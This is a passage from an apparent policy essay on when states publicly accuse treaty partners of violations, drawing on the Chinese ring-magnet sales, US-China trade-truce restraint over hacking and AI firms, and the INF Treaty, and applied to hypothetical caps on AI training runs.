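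Critics replied that China had only repeated an old promise. It had said since 1984 that it did not spread nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had bound it since 1992. The new statement mentioned neither ring magnets nor sales to countries with suspected weapons programmes, and American officials reportedly said that Beijing had refused to make broader pledges in public. The Los Angeles Times reported that China had specifically promised not to sell ring magnets, though that promise may have been private. The agreement had no enforcement procedure. In an opening statement at a House International Relations Committee hearing in June 1996, a speaker warned that "silence is consent" and claimed there was evidence that Chinese officials had orchestrated the sale.

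Washington had tried this bargain before. In 1993 it offered to lift missile sanctions if China promised to stop exporting the parts, without requiring it to admit to past sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers to Waive Sanctions on China*. It used much the same terms in a later dispute, described in the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*. A firm that expects its government to settle this way has little reason to worry about being caught.

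Einhorn answered that ignorance would not excuse Beijing indefinitely. If Washington kept reporting suspicious sales and Beijing kept failing to act, he said, the failure would become "a conscious act of neglect". The principle is reasonable, but its first public test was unimpressive. In October 1996 the press reported that China had supplied a furnace and diagnostic equipment to a Pakistani nuclear facility. Burns said that the United States did not conclude China had broken its May commitment, and a table of ten Chinese cases in the U.S. Senate hearing record lists no formal determination on that one. The report may have been wrong, or the sale may have predated the promise.

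China significantly curtailed its nuclear and missile transfers in the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But Chomsky, in *CRS report warns Chinese entities continue to support Iran, North Korea*, reports that the same office found that companies and individuals in China still export such goods, even though the government has ended its direct involvement. Defenders can say that the state kept its word, while critics can say that the trade moved to private parties whose actions the state could disown.

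### When a company's act counts as the state's

International law's tests for this differ from the one Washington used. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set them out in a series of articles five years after the magnet dispute. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles but did not turn them into a treaty. Courts still often rely on them, and much of the text restates older rules. Four of the articles are relevant to companies.

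| Article | A company's act counts as the state's if | The magnet sale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The company is really an organ of the state, like a ministry or an army | Doubtful, since the corporation was state-owned but separate |
| 5 | The law gives the company some governmental power, and it was using that power | Unlikely, since selling magnets is ordinary commerce |
| 8 | The company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Unproven |
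| 11 | The state later acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own | No, because Beijing never acknowledged the sale |

Article 8 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) generally requires the accuser to show that the state directed or controlled the particular act, so state ownership alone is not enough. The nuclear corporation answered directly to China's cabinet, which means ministers could have ordered the sale, but that does not prove they did. Beijing came closest to meeting Article 11 in February 1996, when a vice foreign minister did not deny the sale and defended it as "peaceful nuclear cooperation". But Article 11 applies only if a state adopts the act as its own, which requires more than defending it.

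Washington's reasoning looks weakest under Article 4. The administration asked whether central, senior-level authorities had known about the sale, but under Article 4 even a junior official who acts in an official capacity acts for the state. If Deutch was right that officials at some level had approved the sale, their approval was China's act, whatever the premier knew. That would not have settled whether China broke the treaty, since the magnets were not on the list of nuclear parts that suppliers had agreed to control.

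### Three secret training runs

Private companies do most frontier AI work in both the United States and China, so the same question would come up after almost any secret training run. The earlier example, in which States A and B agreed to cap training runs, can show how the tests would work.

Suppose a private laboratory in B trains a model above the cap in its own data centre, with its own money, and declares nothing. The laboratory is not an organ of B, and training a commercial model is not a governmental power, so A would have to rely on Article 8. A would need evidence such as a message from a ministry ordering the run. Subsidies and friendly officials would show influence, but probably not control of the run. Article 11 would apply if B's government later announced that the run had been a national project, but probably not if it only used the finished model quietly.

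B would find it harder than China did to plead ignorance, because a cabinet can easily miss a $70,000 sale but is less likely to miss thousands of chips drawing close to full power for two months. However, B can say that the site looked like a busy commercial service, an excuse that A's own analysts might also use. A could also name the laboratory without naming the government, as Washington did with the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026.

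If the laboratory rents servers in a third country, C, through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, little changes legally, because Article 8 is about who gave the orders, not where the machines are. But the evidence is much harder to collect, because the cloud company in C has the usage records, the subsidiary has the contract, and any instructions are in B. B can say that nothing happened on its territory, and C can say that it only rented out computers. Einhorn described this difficulty in collecting evidence with chemical exports to Iran, where buyers used front organisations, false certificates and chains of intermediaries, so investigators could rarely show what the exporter knew.

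A defence contract gives A its best legal case. If B's defence ministry orders a training run above the cap, the laboratory is acting on the state's instructions and the run is B's act under Article 8. But the ministry could instead order a model that performs certain military tasks, leave the method to the laboratory, and then say that nobody authorised a forbidden run. The commission's commentary gives this reply some support, since a state that issues lawful instructions is not generally responsible for a contractor who clearly goes beyond them. A would argue that everyone involved knew the tasks required a run of that size. To prove it, A would need a contract that B keeps secret, and A could lose its source by publishing a stolen copy. Contractors in the Chinese hacking campaign Salt Typhoon raise a similar problem.

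### Making the state answerable for its companies

Negotiators could avoid much of this by writing a stricter rule, because the articles on state responsibility are defaults that governments can replace by agreement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires it to authorise and supervise them. An AI agreement could likewise put a party in breach for any undeclared run on its territory, so A would no longer need to find the message from the ministry.

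This is a strong answer to the problem of attribution, and it would have removed the excuse Washington accepted in 1996. But officials do not always read broad wording strictly. At the 1997 hearing, Levin asked Einhorn about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to help anyone "in any way" to acquire chemical weapons. Einhorn first said that a "knowing" sale of ingredients to a weapons programme would violate it. Levin pointed out that American law already required knowledge and asked whether the convention was broader. Einhorn thought it seemed to be and offered to get a legal analysis. Negotiators who want a ban to apply regardless of knowledge should say so in the text.

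The parties would also need to decide what each state is promising. A duty to make reasonable efforts would revive the 1996 dispute in another form, because B could produce its licensing rules and inspection schedule and say that one company had slipped through. A duty to ensure that no forbidden run takes place would be clearer. But if that duty covered only runs on a state's own territory, C would be answerable for the run on the rented servers, while B's laboratory kept the model. The agreement would also have to cover runs that a party's companies control abroad.

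Even under the strictest rule, A would have to establish that a forbidden run had happened. The earlier estimates of 80 per cent for the breach and 80 per cent for the state's role gave a p of 64 per cent. Under the strict rule only the first estimate counts, so p rises to 80 per cent. Suppose that exposing a true breach does as much good as a false charge does harm, and that the losses from trade, a renewed race and politics equal 40 per cent of that amount. The threshold for accusing is then 70 per cent, so A would make the accusation under the strict rule but stay silent without it.

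The gain may be smaller in practice, because the strict rule also changes what A is accusing B of. Failing to control a company is a lesser charge than deceiving a treaty partner, so exposing it may be worth less. If V falls by a quarter and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 80 per cent and A no longer has a reason to speak. A false charge might also do less harm, and if F fell by the same amount, the threshold would be about 77 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a treaty can settle who is legally responsible and still leave the accuser nearly indifferent between speaking and staying silent.

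B would also have a new reply. It could close the laboratory, punish the director and tell A that it had dealt with the matter, much as Beijing did when it removed the official at the nuclear corporation. A might have no way to learn whether the director had been following orders, or whether a copy of the model had survived. The same rule would also apply to A, so secret AI work by one of its own companies would put it in breach even if nobody in its government knew. Both sides would therefore have a reason to prefer looser wording when they negotiate.

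## How trade ties held back US action on Chinese hacking and AI firms

In the ring-magnet dispute, American exporters stood to lose billions of dollars if Washington punished China. By 2025 Washington also had to consider that China could withhold minerals it refined and American manufacturers relied on. Between December 2025 and June 2026, news organisations reported three cases in which the Trump administration had prepared action against Chinese organisations and then held it back, apparently to protect a trade agreement.

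### The truce and the dependence behind it

Trump and Xi reached the trade truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. It paused a trade war in which each country had tried to exploit what the other needed. China's strongest leverage was its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, electronics and missiles, and of several minerals that chipmakers use. China has 91 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining and 94 per cent of its magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). It also produces 99 per cent of primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for President Biden's chip restrictions.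 It added controls on rare earths in late 2025, and the pressure helped make Washington back down.

The United States had advanced chips and a large market. Chinese AI companies cannot freely buy the best American processors, so many rent computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and that smuggled chips would supply another 7 per cent.

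Under the truce, Washington dropped a threatened 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. It also halved its tariff over fentanyl ingredients to 10 per cent, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025). China suspended its newest rare-earth controls, promised general export licences for several minerals and ended its investigations of American chip companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Each side also suspended a further 24 per cent tariff on the other's goods. The truce originally ran until 10 November 2026. In September, the two leaders extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate*. Because the truce needs renewing so often, either side can threaten to let it lapse at almost any time.

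Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told the Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper that China had made it "very clear" that stable relations meant no more export controls or similar measures. She thought Beijing's willingness to restrict rare earths "ties the president's hands".

### Sanctions on China's spy ministry

On 3 December 2025, five weeks into the truce, the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. The sanctions would have been a response to Salt Typhoon, a years-long hacking campaign that penetrated telephone companies in the United States and elsewhere, as well as the network of one state's Army National Guard. Citing several American officials and others familiar with the matter, the newspaper said the administration did not want to derail the truce and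 would not enact major new export controls against China either. Reuters could not immediately verify the report and got no immediate reply from the White House, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025).

A week later the Treasury declined to comment on the pause. An unnamed American official told Axios, for *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*, that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security". In defending the bargain, the official did not deny that the sanctions were on hold, but pointed out that China had agreed to keep rare earths flowing, buy American crops and crack down on fentanyl ingredients, and that the best Nvidia chips were still under export controls.

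The US government had withheld a penalty in this case, but its accusation was already public. In November 2024, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. In August 2025, under Trump, US agencies and their foreign partners named three Chinese companies that they said supplied China's intelligence services. The government therefore did not fully overlook the violation, but a ministry has little reason to stop if publicity is the only consequence.

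The effect of the pause went beyond one set of sanctions. Axios found that the administration had not publicly responded to any of several Chinese cyberattacks on government agencies over the previous year. When hackers used an AI model made by the American company Anthropic to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign, the company itself uncovered the evidence of China's involvement.

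Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave Axios reasons not to overstate the pause's importance: earlier administrations had also toned down their criticism of China during economic negotiations, and the US could still indict individual hackers, refuse visas or strike back online. But he said it would be unfortunate if the pause turned out to be "more than a short-term, tactical decision". A year later, there are still no known sanctions on the ministry over Salt Typhoon.

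Trade with China does not explain all of Washington's leniency over the hacking. In November 2025, the Federal Communications Commission voted to roll back security rules for telephone companies introduced in response to the Salt Typhoon hacks. Those rules applied to American companies, and Beijing had no obvious reason to want them gone.

### "Focus on Iran and Russia"

In February 2026 Alper reported that the administration had shelved a longer list of measures before a meeting between Trump and Xi. The list included a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment to American data centres. Four people told her that the government had also put on hold proposed bans on TP-Link routers, on the American internet businesses of China Unicom and China Mobile, and on Chinese electric trucks and buses. Two of her sources said officials had designed all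 of these measures to stop Beijing from collecting sensitive data or positioning itself to sabotage infrastructure.

Two sources also said that after the truce, leaders at the Commerce Department told the staff who police foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". Iran is not considered a technology threat on the scale of China, so the instruction would have moved the office away from its largest subject. The department did not comment on the change, but said it was using its powers to "address national security risks from foreign technology" and would continue to. It had removed the office's head in January.

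The truce may have halted a process that was already slow. Alper's sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible, had delayed the measures through much of 2025, before the truce, because he wanted approval from the White House and from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. TP-Link, which says it is an independent American company and poses no security risk, had also proposed ways to address the department's concerns. Two sources said this opened the way to a milder rule on its routers, so at least one of the bans might have been narrowed even without pressure from Beijing.

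Unlike the Salt Typhoon sanctions, most of these measures were precautions. A ban on Chinese equipment in data centres guards against what Beijing might do with it and requires no proof of wrongdoing. In treaty terms, it is closer to tightening inspection than to punishing a breach. The case is still relevant to covert AI work because a government that stops looking for threats from a partner is less likely to find evidence it would have to act on.

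### The list that nobody published

On 17 June 2026 Reuters reported that the US administration had held off from adding DeepSeek, a Chinese AI startup, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exports to foreign organisations on the list need a licence, which is usually refused. The interagency committee that decides on listings had approved the additions in 2025. It includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Its approval normally leads to a listing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Two sources told Reuters that the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

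This time Washington withheld an accusation as well as a penalty, because a listing publicly names the company and gives the government's grounds. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. But an interview does not commit the government as a published finding does, and it does not restrict exports.

China's foreign ministry responded to the report by criticising the Entity List in general. Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), said the delay, if true, was "a positive signal". But Washington had not stopped naming Chinese companies. Less than two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmakers BYD and NIO to a list of companies it links to the Chinese military, and Beijing had objected strongly to that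 as well.

As of 12 November 2026, the Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. On 23 November the department filed a rule adding seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. DeepSeek and CXMT were not among the companies named in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and in the rule the department claims only a "significant risk" of diversion, not that any took place.

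In November, Washington issued a rule on renting American chips through foreign data centres, so the reported freeze on major new export controls is also over. It is less certain whether the department has revived any of the measures shelved in February. One of Alper's sources thought the office's new head might revive them if relations soured after the summit, then planned for April. The summit took place in May, and relations afterwards were good enough for Trump and Xi to meet twice more by the end of November.

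Washington did impose one penalty during the truce. On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over stolen AI trade secrets. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, recorded the action in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). A jury had convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, although a judge later dismissed the espionage charges and the Justice Department is appealing. Beijing promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026). The targets were a startup, the incubator that funded it and three companies linked to the incubator. Much of the evidence had already come out at trial, so p in the decision rule was high. T was low because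 Beijing had less at stake than it would have if Washington punished its spy ministry or a leading chipmaker.

### Retaliation or lobbying

Trade ties can restrain a government in two ways. The other state may retaliate, for example by cutting off minerals. Companies at home may also lobby against a penalty because they would lose customers, and they would do this even if the other state had promised not to retaliate. Both raise T, the trade at risk, but they need different remedies. New mines and refineries would reduce the fear of retaliation but not the lobbying.

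One way to tell them apart is to ask which American companies each measure would have hurt. Sanctions on the Ministry of State Security would have cost exporters little directly, since a spy agency is not an important customer. Bans on Chinese routers, trucks and data-centre equipment would have hurt some American buyers but helped American manufacturers. Lobbying by exporters is therefore a poor explanation for the first two decisions, unless exporters feared retaliation. It is a more plausible explanation for the third, because a listing would stop American companies selling to DeepSeek and CXMT, but Reuters' sources mentioned only tension with Beijing.

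The best evidence about motives comes from the dispute over Megaspeed, because some of the people involved spoke on the record. Bessent said several departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months", but "Commerce has the pen", as Rogelberg reported in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (2026). Trump then conceded that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing and said that without a delay "you could have a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. Presidents seldom explain so plainly why their government held back, but Trump was defending a colleague under attack and had reason to choose a flattering explanation.

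Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, gave a fuller account based on six unnamed sources. They reported that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted pressure to carry it out. At the November meeting in the Oval Office, Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick earlier that day and did not immediately comment on the other claims. Several sources clearly sided with Lutnick's opponents, so the account may make him look more isolated than he was.

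Nvidia's lobbying is easier to see in Trump's December 2025 decision to let it sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for 25 per cent for the US government. Nvidia had lobbied hard for those sales. Caputo and Curi write that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would discourage it from developing its own. The scale of the trade gives Nvidia a large stake in good relations. Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data from a congressional committee reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

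Nvidia had much less to lose from the Megaspeed listing itself. It had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025. The Justice and Commerce departments confirmed this in a statement quoted by Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The seventeen months of delay that followed protected no Nvidia sales to Megaspeed, though they may have spared Nvidia some awkward publicity.

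The evidence therefore supports fear of retaliation as the main reason for the three reported decisions, and lobbying as a main reason for the chip sales. This conclusion depends heavily on what officials were willing to tell reporters, and officials would rather say they were preventing a trade war than that a company had persuaded them. Huang's argument also makes the influence of lobbying harder to identify, because an official who believes that sales to China serve national security would support them without further lobbying.

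In the 1996 ring-magnet dispute, the Treasury and the US Trade Representative's office joined Commerce in doubting the case for sanctions. In 2026 both pressed Commerce to act, so a department's trade role did not determine its position. Commerce was able to hold out against the other departments because it controlled the list. It gave way after reports about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive made its inaction a public embarrassment. American intelligence reportedly suspected the executive of spying for China.

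### Beijing holds back as well

The November rules gave Beijing a reason to retaliate. Its commerce ministry complained that they broke the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. Beijing could have hurt American chipmakers simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony end as scheduled on 27 November.

On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension into January instead. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told Bloomberg that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China still had "many options", The Straits Times reported. Beijing said publicly that Washington had broken an understanding but kept the penalty in reserve, which is much the same choice that Washington made over Salt Typhoon.

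Xi had his own reasons to avoid a quarrel. He faced a party leadership congress in 2027 and a continuing purge of senior officials, and was due to meet Trump again in Florida in December. Trump had also just helped Huang, who advocates selling chips to China, return to his job at Nvidia after a brief resignation. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained "a re-escalation switch".

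China has sometimes been less patient. On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon extended its list, Beijing put ten American organisations on its own export control list, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*. This stopped Chinese suppliers from sending them goods with both civilian and military uses, but the truce survived.

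These events are a rough test of Lutnick's warning. Washington adopted the kind of controls he had said would start a trade war, and within days Beijing renewed a concession. The officials who delayed action to avoid retaliation may therefore have overestimated T. But the controls had barely taken effect, and China's response will depend on how strictly Washington enforces them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the Megaspeed listing was worded strongly enough to block chip sales to the company, though the Commerce Department rejected his reading. Beijing might also react differently to a listing of DeepSeek.

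### Does delay buy time?

The most persuasive defence of the policy is that a country should not start a fight while it depends on its opponent for supplies. If Washington maintains the truce, American companies can build mines, refineries and magnet factories, and a later president can punish Chinese hacking without fear of a shortage. In November, Trump told reporters at a summit in Manila that the United States would "catch" China in rare earths within ten months, according to Freedom Bunker.

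That seems very unlikely with China so far ahead, and the same article reports that Chinese dominance is expected to last until at least 2030. Research on the 2018 and 2019 tariffs, described in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief*, found that American companies took an average of three years to find a new Asian supplier outside China. At that pace, a company that started looking when the truce began would finish in late 2028. Replacing Chinese refining might take longer, because suppliers elsewhere would first have to build the plants.

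Delay can also make the United States dependent on China in new ways. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Alper that while the United States was trying to escape Beijing's hold over rare earths, it was letting Beijing acquire "new areas of leverage" in telecommunications, data centres and electric vehicles. American data-centre capacity may grow by nearly 120 per cent by 2030, so Chinese equipment that operators install now would be expensive to remove later. China can also use the delay to improve its own chips. Huang argues that sales of American chips slow that effort, but the sales also give Chinese companies more computing power in the meantime.

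The defence works better for some measures than for others. Washington could impose sanctions on the Ministry of State Security in 2029 and still show Beijing that hacking has consequences. But some evidence loses value over time, and the decision rule from the first section shows why that matters. Suppose that exposing a breach is worth 100 (V), a false charge does 50 in harm (F), and a renewed race and political embarrassment together do 10 (R and L). With 80 at risk in trade (T), the government needs to be 93 per cent sure before it speaks. If three years of building refineries cut the trade at risk to 40, the threshold falls to 67 per cent. But if the exposure is worth only 60 by then, the threshold is 91 per cent, and the government has gained almost nothing by waiting.

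Action against a secret training run would lose its value much sooner than that. If state A in the earlier example waited three years to become less dependent on B's exports, B could by then have finished the model, used it to develop its successors and erased the records.

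## Fear of starting a race and the slow accusation over the INF Treaty

In May 2013 an American official told Russia privately that the United States suspected it of breaking the INF Treaty, but the United States did not accuse Russia publicly until July 2014. Trade played little visible part in the delay. American officials did say they wanted to avoid a new arms race, so we can learn more about R, the expected harm from a renewed race, from this case than from the trade disputes with China.

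### A missile tested in two ways

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Inspections ended in May 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

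The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and a party could test those on land if it used a fixed launcher built only for tests. In November 2018, Coats explained how Russia had used this exception in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Russia first launched a new cruise missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher and flew it well over 500 kilometres, which would have been lawful for a ship-launched missile. It then launched the same missile from a mobile launcher and flew it less than 500 kilometres. Each kind of test looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile that could fly a distance the treaty banned.

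The tests began in 2008. Gordon's *US Says Russia Violated Arms Treaty* (2014) reports that the Obama administration considered them a compliance concern by the end of 2011 and began to tell members of Congress. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013. The administration briefed NATO allies in January 2014. When the press reported that briefing, the State Department confirmed only the "possibility" of a violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises INF Concerns With Russia*.

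In early July the president's most senior advisers agreed unanimously that Russia had committed a serious violation, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Says Russia Tested Cruise Missile, Violating Treaty* (2014). On 17 July a House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject, using the title of Iklé's article. PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of violating arms control treaty by testing cruise missile* (2014) reported that Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin on 28 July and that the State Department was due to publish the finding the next day.

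The finding neither named the missile nor described the evidence. For more than four years, Russia denied that any such missile existed, according to the State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia began to deploy the missile in December 2016. Christopher Ford, a White House official, named it in a speech on 29 November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Moscow then admitted that it had the missile but said it could not fly far enough to violate the treaty. Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

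### Why the accusation took so long

The official explanation for the slow accusation is that the evidence was weak. Gottemoeller told a House hearing in December 2015 that Russia could at first have been testing a lawful missile for ships or aircraft, and that Washington learned only later in the test series that this one was for launch from the ground. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, so analysts could not determine the range from one short flight. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) adds that the split test programme may partly explain why the Obama administration never published a "smoking gun".

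Soon after the finding, the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested two other possibilities. Intelligence agencies might have argued for years about what the missile could do, or a test in 2012 or 2013 might have been the first to exceed the limit. Coats's account makes the second possibility less likely, since he says the long flights came first, but it doesn't rule out a long argument inside the agencies.

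Weak evidence explains the delay up to 2011 well, but it explains less of the delay after May 2013, when officials were confident enough to confront Moscow. However, a government can ask a question in private on weaker evidence than it needs for a formal charge.

Officials also hoped that Russia would come back into compliance, which is easier for a violator that nobody has denounced. Gottemoeller (2015) testified that Washington kept reminding Moscow that its violation would lead to a "needless and costly action-reaction cycle". In December 2014 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, said that his department did not want an "escalatory cycle", according to a Department of Defense account of his testimony. These statements are the most direct evidence that officials feared a race, but both came after the public finding, so they better explain why Washington was slow to respond than why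 it was slow to accuse Russia publicly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Explores INF Responses* reported that McKeon did call deploying American ground-launched cruise missiles an "option to explore". Reif's *U.S. Broadens Response on INF Treaty* (2016) reported that a year later the administration had apparently settled on a response to Russia that went beyond the missile.

In February 2014 two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether the administration had kept quiet about the missile to avoid disturbing the Senate's debate on New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010. By its own account, the administration reached its conclusion about the missile a year later, so the senators' suspicion can be right only if officials understood the early tests sooner than they have admitted.

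The suspicion is more plausible for 2013. That June, weeks after Gottemoeller's private approach, Obama proposed further nuclear cuts, which would have been hard to defend while accusing Russia of cheating. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2013) suggested on 2 July that the administration might see pressing Russia on compliance as "an obstacle to its arms-control agenda". The writer saw no sign that anyone had raised the issue with Moscow, and American officials later ruled out the missile he suspected. Schneider, in *Arms Control*, argues more generally that Washington has long ranked compliance below its other interests with Moscow.

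By July 2014, the United States had much less to protect by delaying its accusation. Russia had annexed Crimea, prospects for another arms deal were poor, and newspapers had already reported the suspicion. The evidence had also improved, so the timing of the accusation fits all three explanations. Only internal records could show how much each mattered.

### When exposure spreads the breach

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing a violation can damage an agreement, although publicity is usually defended as a way to shame the violator and reassure everyone else. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns of cheating may decide that fewer governments respect the rule than it had thought, and that breaking it would do little harm to its own reputation. Under their threat mechanism, a state learns that a neighbour or enemy has become more dangerous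 and breaks the rule to defend itself.

In the model, a well-informed state, the enforcer, discovers a breach that a third state doesn't know about. The enforcer can reveal the breach or take a small loss to hide it. If the enforcer reveals it, the violator either backs down or accepts punishment, and the third state then decides whether to keep following the rule. The enforcer does better by hiding the breach only if the violator won't back down and the third state would keep following the rule as long as it didn't know about the breach.

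| | Others would probably follow | Others would probably not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Violator would probably back down | Reveal (South Korea) | Reveal |
| Violator would probably persist | Hide (Israel) | Reveal (Brazil) |

Carnegie and Carson compared this with how Washington handled 13 cases of secret nuclear weapons work after 1968, using many declassified documents. It hid what it knew in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. By 1969 Washington had concluded that Israel had a weapon and would not give it up. Officials feared that if this became known, Arab states would seek Soviet protection or their own bombs, and other governments would stay out of the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger said that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Washington also expected Brazil to resist pressure, but it did not expect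 Argentina to respond by building a bomb, and it did not hide the Brazilian programme.

The documents show what officials feared, but not whether they were right, since nobody can observe what an announcement about Israel would have caused. The *New York Times* reported on the Israeli arsenal in 1970 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived, although the official silence left other governments room for doubt. The sample is also small and covers one country's handling of one kind of weapon. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they defied a norm without breaking a promise. Carnegie and Carson count confidential briefings to other governments and authorised leaks as publicity, so some of the breaches they class as revealed never led to a public accusation.

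They also accept that hiding breaches harms the agreement, because members who know that the enforcer sometimes keeps quiet may suspect cheating even when there is none, and arm against it.

Their argument depends on a third state, which the INF case lacks. The United States was the only party to the treaty apart from Russia and other former Soviet republics, and it was both the accuser and the country most likely to answer the Russian missile by building its own.

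### What the end of the treaty shows

The fear seems to have been justified. Washington accused Russia, Russia did not comply, and the treaty ended five years later. The accusation also helped Americans who wanted the banned weapons back. In the defence act for 2018, Congress ordered the Pentagon to start developing a conventional ground-launched missile with a range the treaty prohibited. Putin said in December 2018 that if the United States built such missiles, Russia would do the same.

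But Russia was already building the banned missiles. It had finished flight tests by 2015 and had fielded several battalions by late 2018. Trump also gave a reason for leaving that was unrelated to the accusation: China had never joined the treaty and was expanding its own force of these missiles.

Accusing Russia and leaving the treaty were separate decisions, and many people who supported the accusation opposed withdrawal. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, testified in July 2014 that withdrawal would free Russia from its legal obligations and bring the United States no apparent advantage. In Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*, he noted that Reagan pressed Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar while still observing the ABM Treaty. Stephen Rademaker, another witness, said withdrawal would "actually be welcomed in Moscow", ExchangeMonitor reported.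 The treaty lasted five years after the accusation, so the accusation alone did not set off a race.

Critics of the delay draw the opposite lesson. Coats believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained while it secretly built a force of illegal missiles. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper from a hawkish research institute, Dodge (2026) argues that democracies lose valuable time by waiting until a violation is undeniable. But she also notes that Russia expanded its forbidden activities after the public finding, so an earlier accusation probably would not have stopped them. Washington more likely lost time to prepare defences and persuade its allies than a chance to save the treaty. Even that loss may have been modest, since Defence Secretary James Mattis said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

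### How an accusation could free the accuser's laboratories

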